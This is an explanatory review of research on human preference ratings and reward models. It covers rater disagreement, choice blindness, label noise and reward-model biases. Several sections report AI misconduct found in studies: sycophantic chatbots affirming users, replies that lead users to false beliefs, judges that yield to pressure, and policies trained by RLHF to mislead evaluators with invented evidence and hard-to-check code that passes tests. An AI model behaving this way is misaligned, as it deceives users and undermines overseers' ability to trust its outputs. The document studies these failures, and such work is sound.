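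People can misjudge a model even after using it. In another task, 350 people spent half an hour on crosswords with a model to consult. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their answers on only one. On one puzzle from the New York Times, people who used it did significantly worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident mistakes seemed helpful. In one example, TextBabbage named the United States as the winner of the 2018 football World Cup.

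In a multiple-choice quiz, by contrast, users' ratings did identify the best model. People who consulted TextDavinci rated its helpfulness 4.6 out of 5 and got 69% of those questions right. The other three models were rated less helpful, and their users got between 48% and 54% right. HALIE therefore shows that a rating can depend heavily on what the rater has just had to do with the output, but it doesn't establish whether users or outsiders generally judge better.

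### Ratings after days and weeks

Several studies from 2026 followed people for longer than the few minutes in *RLHS*. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) asked participants how likely they were to recommend the method they had used to set goals. Immediately afterwards, the average was 6.8 for an AI chatbot and 4.7 for the control condition, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference had shrunk to 0.32 standard deviations, so the first ratings favoured the right method but overstated its advantage.

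A trial of AI help for people preparing to see a doctor is harder to interpret. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 77% of people who used the standard version were satisfied right afterwards, compared with 62% of the control group. After 14 days, the groups didn't differ significantly in whether the visit had matched their expectations or whether they had used the topics they prepared. But few people answered the second survey, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

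Ratings from ordinary use suggest that people can turn against advice once they see its results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to flag conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions they wouldn't endorse. Users rated these conversations above average.

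When a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, users who had acted against their own values, or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, gave a thumbs up much less often than average. Many expressed regret. Some had sent a personal message that Claude drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false.

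This matches the pattern in the shop, with real users and a much larger model, but it is weaker evidence about causes because people who regret something may return mainly to complain, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using its scores to choose the best of up to 32 replies did not much change how common potentially harmful replies were. A company's reward model therefore need not share all the biases of its users' ratings, though this one didn't correct them either.

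Time alone may not change a rating. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought, while others used a neutral one or one designed to challenge them. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no chatbot.

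Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood by it. But they showed no gain in intellectual humility and didn't feel better understood by other people. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to.

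The shoppers changed their ratings because someone told them that the television didn't have 8K. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had three weeks of hindsight, but no one told them that the chatbot was affecting how they felt about their friends. They would have had to notice a small change in their own lives and trace it back to the conversations. The person who requested the code comment is even less likely to reconsider, however long a developer waits before asking for a rating, because the comment confuses someone else.

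## How consistent are raters, and how much inconsistency can a reward model absorb?

Raters are only moderately consistent. Two people who compare the same pair of outputs typically agree 60% to 80% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. A reward model can absorb much of this inconsistency if the mistakes are random, because it learns from many comparisons. It can't absorb a mistake that most raters share, and the usual measures of consistency don't detect shared mistakes.

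A developer can check whether raters agree with each other, whether a rater would make the same choice again, and whether raters' choices match the intended standard. With a context mismatch, raters can pass the first two checks and still fail the third. Suppose every rater has read the conversation and always prefers the code with the comment "X now set to Z as requested". These raters agree perfectly with each other and with themselves. But if only 38% of later readers prefer that version, as in the earlier worked example, the raters match a later reader's choice 38% of the time.

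### Agreement between raters

Published agreement rates come from different tasks. Stiennon and colleagues chose between summaries themselves and compared their choices with the raters', and Bai and colleagues did the same for chat replies. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers.

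| Source | Outputs | Whose choices | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Raters and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Raters and other raters | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Chat replies | Raters and researchers | About 63% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026 | Research reports | Experts and other experts | 71% |
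| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Chat replies | Raters and their own earlier choices | 68% |

The figures for summaries come closest to measuring agreement with an intended standard, because the researchers had defined a good summary by what someone without the post would get from it. Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But the researchers disagreed on 27% of comparisons, so their definition left a lot to individual judgement. On the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. When they discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore probably came from oversights rather than lasting differences in taste, although discussion can also lead colleagues to agree on a mistake.

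The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The gain was small partly because the researchers were inconsistent themselves. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and dropping labels that raters had little confidence in made it worse, presumably because even an unreliable label carries some information.

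Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement between their raters and researchers poor. They had chosen raters for the quality of their writing and conversation, not for agreement, and they suspected that the 320 or so comparisons they checked were unrepresentative. The raters had also written the requests, while the researchers read the conversations afterwards and had to infer what each rater wanted. This difference could have caused disagreement even when both groups judged carefully, but nobody measured how much of the disagreement it explained.

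Agreement also depends on whether raters may call a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the judgements of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Raters agree much less on harder questions. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people chose the better of two research proposals, and their choices had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. For both kappa and alpha, 0 means chance agreement.

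The diffusion model study excluded the sixth rater, who agreed with the other raters less than they agreed with one another. This is a reasonable precaution against carelessness. But if five raters judge a code comment for the person who requested it and a sixth judges it for the maintainer who will read it later, the same rule removes the only rater who considered the later reader.

### Agreement with oneself

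The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Participants were judging for themselves, not for a later reader, and still repeated only 68% of their choices. Some of the other 32% may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. They repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". That difference is what one would expect, but with only 75 comparisons it could be chance.

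The researchers trained their own reward model only on the strong preferences. Stiennon and colleagues' experience suggests that this discards useful data. The two findings are compatible because weak preferences can help in training, where errors partly cancel, and still be a poor test of whether a model is right.

A rater can also be consistent about overall quality but inconsistent about missing context. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) examines spoken descriptions of what happens on screen, which help blind and partially sighted people follow a film. An Italian and a German expert rated some of the descriptions twice. Their overall ratings were consistent (kappas of 0.72 and 0.80), but their use of the error label "contextual gap" was barely more consistent than chance (kappa of 0.04).

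Like a later reader, a blind listener lacks context that a sighted rater has, in this case the picture. If the label means what its name suggests, the result fits the idea that people who have the context find it hard to tell when others will need it. But there was only one rater per language, and kappa is unreliable for errors that raters seldom mark. The result also shows only that raters don't mark the same gaps twice, not that they tend to overlook them.

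### Different scores for the same thing

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether ratings reflect a stable preference before deciding how to combine them. It draws on political science, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

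They looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful requests were. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similarly worded items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

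Both figures probably count some reasonable judgements as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same reply to the same prompt, and a different reply can deserve a different score. When the researchers checked a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs they count. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs.

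The three pairs they considered equivalent give a better measure of consistency. On those, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

In PRISM, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the person had no real preference. But the person's standard may have changed, since the reply is good as a greeting but shows almost nothing about what the chatbot can do.

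The greeting was one of 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause:

- In 25, the person seemed to have no preference.
- In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot.
- In four, the person seemed to have misread or misunderstood something.
- In one, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

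The sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common each cause is among ratings in general. The sorting was also partly circular. The researchers assumed that nobody has a stable preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so all 18 such cases predictably ended up in the "no preference" group.

The preferences that people formed on the spot are more relevant to context mismatch. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer is balanced by one standard and evasive by another, and the score may depend on which standard comes to mind. A rater judging a code comment might likewise think of the requester on Monday and the maintainer on Tuesday. Repeating the comparison would reveal that inconsistency, but it wouldn't identify a rater who thinks of the requester every time. Ghafouri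 and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency.

Measuring inconsistency with scores out of 100 may also exaggerate the problem for reward models. A rater who changes a reply's score from 50 to 100 may still prefer it to the same alternative, and a comparison records only the preference.

### Removing inconsistent raters

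Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. For this result, they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much each person's scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. People who varied less than the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

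The people they removed were not necessarily wrong. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so someone who gives a mild question about self-harm a 10 and a dangerous one a 90 will vary more than someone who gives both a 90, but may be rating more carefully. In simulations with panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when the panel came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. The verdicts therefore depend on which raters a developer keeps. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether removing anyone would improve a reward model.

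They also respond to the objection that existing statistical methods could model the noise, for example by giving each rater their own error rate. They reply that the right remedy depends on the cause. A developer should discard a rating with no preference behind it, but improve the question if its wording affects the rating. They accept that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference, which is how the Bradley-Terry model would treat it.

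Another objection is that inconsistency averages out. One reply is that inconsistent raters leaned towards leniency, so their influence would remain in the average. This reply is only as reliable as its measure of inconsistency, but averaging doesn't remove errors in one direction, however inconsistency is measured.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, though attention can lapse on a dull item and return for an interesting one. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer could not easily screen for consistent people when hiring.

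They argue that checks need not cost too much, because developers could repeat only a small share of the items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also argue that human feedback still matters as developers train models on tasks that a computer can check, because people still judge what is safe or acceptable. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or how much the problems affect finished models.

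### Choices that people don't remember making

A 2026 experiment tested people for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone misreports your choice. The researchers recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better reply in 20 pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed participants the reply they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Four of these pages instead showed the rejected reply, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%).

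This doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Participants saw both replies when they chose, but the page that asked for a reason showed only one. They had to remember which reply they had picked to catch the swap, and a person can choose well and then forget. The researchers also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the reply was the wrong one.

The written reasons suggest that many participants remembered more than the 91% implies. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason matched the reply the participant had chosen. For example, one person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared in the chosen reply but not in the one on the page. In 71 cases, the reason was too vague to match either reply. In the remaining 42 undetected cases, participants defended the reply they had rejected by citing its contents. Those 42 are the best evidence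 that people can invent reasons for a choice they didn't make. They don't show which reply the participants would choose if they saw both again, which the memory study tested directly by repeating the comparison.

The result is more troubling for developers who use written reasons to check raters' judgement. NVIDIA's raters, for example, explained each preference in a sentence or two. If a rater writes that the comment "makes the change clear", the developer can't be sure that this was why the rater chose it, or that they considered a maintainer at all.

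The researchers ran a similar test on 15 AI models that might replace human raters. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and then received a message that treated the other reply as its choice. The models accepted the false claim between 0% and 34% of the time. When the researchers removed a model's earlier reasoning and left only its choice, acceptance could rise from near zero to over 50%. The models had apparently caught the error by checking their earlier reasoning. When a message reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, nearly all the models gave in.

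These were mostly small or older models, and an AI judge normally gives its verdict without anyone arguing back. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the verdicts developers use in training. It does suggest that asking an AI judge to confirm its choice is a poor way to check that choice.

### How much random error a reward model absorbs

To measure the effect of mistaken labels, the same researchers took 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the results. They then tested the models on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

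They tracked the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen reply outscores the rejected one. They estimated that swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and that halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen reply scored higher, barely changed. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with the last two columns derived from the two before them.

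| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Verdicts that differ from the original model's | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 31% | 13% |

Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which reply scores higher, not on how much higher. Suppose 95% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, which corresponds to a score difference of about 3. Swapping 15% of the labels at random lowers A's share to about 82% and halves the difference to about 1.5, but A still scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, swapping 25% of the labels is always enough to halve a difference, so the formula alone can't explain why the larger model's differences didn't halve until 33% were swapped. Larger models may be more robust, but two models are too few to establish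 that.

A smaller margin still matters, because the policy learns from the size of the difference. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better output by 148, while a difference of 0.25 multiplies them by only 12. A developer could compensate by lowering β, but this would also strengthen the effect of anything else the reward model has learned. For example, length counted for relatively more as the raters' signal weakened. The correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

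The table also shows that accuracy can stay stable while many verdicts change. With 30% of labels swapped, the model's verdict changed on a fifth of the pairs, but most of the changes cancelled out. Some verdicts would differ even between two models trained on identical labels. Most of the changes were probably on close pairs, where a small shift in either score reverses the order.

Errors on close pairs probably do the most practical harm. If 95 of 100 raters prefer A, 45 would have to switch to produce a tie, but if 55 prefer A, only five would. A shared liking for comments can therefore decide close comparisons without changing the result of obvious ones. A wrong label on an obvious pair shifts the reward model's scores more than one on a close pair, because the model assigns that label a low probability, but many correct labels on similar pairs counteract the shift.

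Close pairs also matter more as training goes on, because a good policy produces mostly good outputs, which the reward model then has to rank. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. They suggest this may be because good replies are harder to tell apart, or because their dataset contained fewer of them.

The label-swapping study also used its reward models for best-of-n selection and had a separate model score the selected replies. With the original labels, selection improved that independent score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, selection did no better than picking at random, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the reward model's own score for the selected reply kept rising as n increased, because the highest of 16 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who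 watched only that score would have seen what looked like steady progress.

A reward model can be more reliable than the raters whose judgments it was trained on. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, presumably because it had averaged out some of the raters' individual mistakes. A model can also match an expert's choice more often than two experts agree with each other. If 83% of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would agree only about 72% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual expert's choice 83% of the time. The limit on how well a model can predict experts' choices could therefore be higher than the experts' agreement rate of 71.4%, which *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats as a practical upper limit.

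These figures are all for errors scattered at random. A context mismatch concentrates errors in one kind of comparison, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to their effect. Suppose 5% of comparisons differ in whether the code has a comment that narrates the change, and raters choose the version with the comment 38% of the time when judging as later readers but 62% when judging as the requester. Only 1.2% of all labels change. Even if the developer tested the reward model against later readers' choices, its accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. But in the earlier worked example, the same preference was enough to put such comments in 89% of the trained model's outputs.

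### Could strain shift raters' choices?

Working conditions might also bias raters in one direction. In a paper first posted in July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The strain might come from other work, such as labelling violent content, or from comparing replies about abuse or suicide.

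The hypothesis that strain makes raters favour validating replies is untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the authors say that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. If strain affected a fifth of judgements and made raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, they would choose it 53% of the time instead of 50%, and its score would rise by about 0.12. With β at 0.1, training would roughly triple the reply's odds.

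The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material, but only companies and their contractors hold the records it needs. Outsiders could test whether models are more validating in conversations about distress than in neutral ones, but a company might have trained for that deliberately. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

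Repeating comparisons would reveal this effect only if the rater's strain changed between sessions. A rater who was equally exhausted on both days could give the same answers twice.

### When disagreement isn't error

Raters can also disagree because more than one answer is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written responses to prompts about local life. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. A majority accepted more than one response for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%).

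The researchers argue that keeping only the most popular response discards legitimate views. Their clearest example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Neither group is careless, and collecting more ratings would not settle which date to give.

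The 79% figure shows that participants were generous, not that they belonged to groups with different values. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The evidence for different values comes from participants' written justifications, some of which Chua and colleagues trace to coherent local or cultural points of view.

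A reward model also keeps more of this variety than their argument suggests. If raters split evenly between two good responses, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score. The variety is lost mainly in later training, which can turn a slight majority among raters into a model that almost always gives the preferred response.

Some disagreement about code comments is legitimate too. A requester who is learning to program may want every line explained, while an experienced maintainer may not. But two raters can also disagree because one pictured the requester and the other the maintainer, when they would agree if they had the same reader in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that a developer fix the question if raters have understood it differently, but say the developer may want to preserve both views if raters hold different values. The raters' choices can be split the same way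 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from an agreement rate which response is appropriate.

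## What have reward models been shown to learn from misjudged comparisons?

Reward models have learned to favour long answers, jargon and vague statements more than people do when they compare the same texts. But no study appears to show a reward model learning a bias because human raters had read a conversation that a later reader hasn't seen. That would take evidence that raters make the mistake, that a reward model trained on their choices repeats it, and that a policy trained against that reward model acts on it. Most studies test only one or two of these steps. *RLHS* examined how a gap in customers' knowledge affected a trained policy, but an AI model played the customers in training.

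### Confident wording hides errors from raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. For some outputs, a hidden instruction told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers marked the errors they noticed. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

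The workers missed factual errors in all three conditions, but they missed more when the output sounded confident. They underestimated the share of outputs containing a factual error by about 5 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't a strictly unbiased standard, but strict marking alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap was about four times as large for assertive outputs as for cautious ones.

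The workers' general impression of an output also seems to have affected how they judged its details. The researchers sometimes showed them outputs that a model had written for a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

A separate group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than a refusal to answer did. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness scores, although assertive outputs may also have been better in other ways.

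In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues trained no reward model and have only preliminary evidence about policies. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with human preferences, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model when people rated their outputs equally good. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that preference training was the cause. The paper also leaves open whether reward models add biases of their own.

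### Reward models that like jargon more than people do

Reward models do seem to add some. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They needed pairs of answers that differed in one feature and as little else as possible, so they made each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
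2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add more of the feature, such as more technical terms.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.

The researchers compared the versions from the second and third steps. Both are rewrites, so any accidental polish from rewriting should affect both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs. Each pair received three judgements, and the majority counted as the human choice. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of their field.

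They measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. A high skew isn't necessarily a fault, since people may like that version too. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. A developer needs both measures because the reward model and the people can have the same skew and still disagree. If each chose the jargon-filled version half the time, but never in the same pair, miscalibration would be 100%.

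Four public reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons, chose the longer version in 60% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 34%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, while people chose it in 21%. The models also preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

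The reward models chose the structured version in 90% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, was only about 15%. Models and people can favor a feature equally often and still disagree on many pairs. With sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 41% of the pairs.

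To find the source of these preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training comparisons, whose labels they treat as human choices. The label favoured the response structured as a list in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one response was a list, and the response containing jargon in 54.4% of those where only one contained jargon.

The reward model probably learned to favour lists because people liked them in both the training data and the controlled pairs. Its preference for jargon is more surprising. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, but people who saw two versions of the same answer chose the one with jargon only 21% of the time. Perhaps jargon tends to appear in answers by models that know the subject, and raters chose those answers for their content. The reward model would then have learned to favour jargon even though no rater misjudged anything. Bharadwaj and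 colleagues suggest that the labels and the controlled choices differ because people notice a feature more when nothing else varies.

They then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on edited pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The original chosen response remained the preferred one, so the feature appeared only in rejected responses. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

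| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, it made the reward models favor the longer version less often but barely raised their agreement with people, so it must have changed the result in many of the wrong pairs. For structure and sycophancy, there was no excess preference to remove, and the correction may have made matters slightly worse. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

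This is good evidence that reward models can have preferences that people don't share. The evidence that these preferences came from the training labels is weaker, because the researchers didn't retrain a model on comparisons without the imbalance. They also didn't train a policy, and they used single questions with no earlier conversation, so their pairs couldn't reveal a context mismatch.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

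A corrected reward model can still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model. They did four training runs with no length penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes, subtracting the penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in the answer.

The penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty is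 the likely cause.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model's score is a × length + b × confidence, with both features measured in standard deviations, and suppose they follow a normal distribution in the starting model's outputs with correlation ρ. With β again as the price of moving away from the starting model, training changes average confidence by

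(b + ρ × a) / β

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for length (a) is 0.5, the reward for confidence (b) is 0.2, and β is 1. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be less confident, so the correlation between length and confidence (ρ) is −0.4. The effects of the two rewards on confidence then cancel, and confidence stays the same. If the developer removes the reward for length, a becomes 0 and confidence rises by 0.2 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had offset it because longer answers had more room for hedging. By the same arithmetic, removing the reward for length lowers accuracy if longer answers were more often correct.

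The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from the policy having less room to work out an answer. But the rise in confidence is what the theory predicts.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test output. In their proof, they construct four starting policies with identical test results but different training outcomes. A developer therefore has to optimise against the corrected reward model, by training or by best-of-n, and measure several features of the resulting outputs.

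A survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found none that reported enough to show the correction had worked. Twelve showed that the policy improved overall but didn't report what happened to a full set of other features. The correction for jargon and vagueness has the same gap, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it only on fixed pairs and RewardBench.

A published correction for length cut the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias, in either direction.

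A developer who penalised comments such as "X now set to Z as requested" could have the same problem. The policy might put its message to the requester in a variable name or a line of printed output, which a test that counted comments wouldn't detect.

### Reward models that make little use of the conversation

A reward model usually receives the whole conversation but may not use much of it. Dou, Chen and colleagues (*Lost in the Context*, 2025) trained a reward model on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, then deleted more and more of the conversation from the beginning and checked how often the model still agreed with the raters.

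| Share of the conversation deleted | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The reward model lost only 3.5 points when 90% of the conversation was missing. Dou and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut and that its scores depended mostly on the reply. They also found that its attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text, were low for the conversation.

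Part of this may be reasonable, because deleting from the beginning leaves the end, which often contains the user's latest request. The researchers found that the information needed to judge a reply tends to be there, and they suspect that this pattern taught the reward model to neglect the rest of the conversation. They also edited some conversations so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the reply's score stayed high. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model's scores for different conversations needn't be on the same scale.

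The proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards attention to the parts of the conversation another language model picks out as relevant. Policies trained against the new reward model did better, especially at summarising, where they won 62% of comparisons with policies trained in the standard way and lost 29%. On unfamiliar comparisons, though, the reward model's average accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter base model.

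A reward model that overlooks the conversation still learns its preferences from raters who saw it, so it may not judge like a later reader who didn't. Suppose raters like a comment that confirms a change because the user has just complained. A reward model that makes little use of the complaint can't learn that the comment is welcome only after one, so it may reward such comments everywhere. The context mismatch could then spread to requests where even the original raters wouldn't have wanted the comment. Dou and colleagues didn't test this, since their comparisons concern replies that people read in the chat.

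### Training that made wrong answers more persuasive

The best-known evidence that the whole chain can fail comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on one of two tasks: choosing between two answers to a question about a long story and arguing for the choice, or writing a program to solve a problem. People then judged whether the outputs were correct.

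For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on users' choices on Arena, the public comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, by writing two or three simple tests.

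Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes for each, with access to the story. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, with the option to run them. In the table, the error rate is the share of judgements that were wrong, and the last column gives the share of incorrect outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after training | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after training |
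|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The judges hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test the students wrote. Models rewarded for true correctness instead improved and misled people far less.

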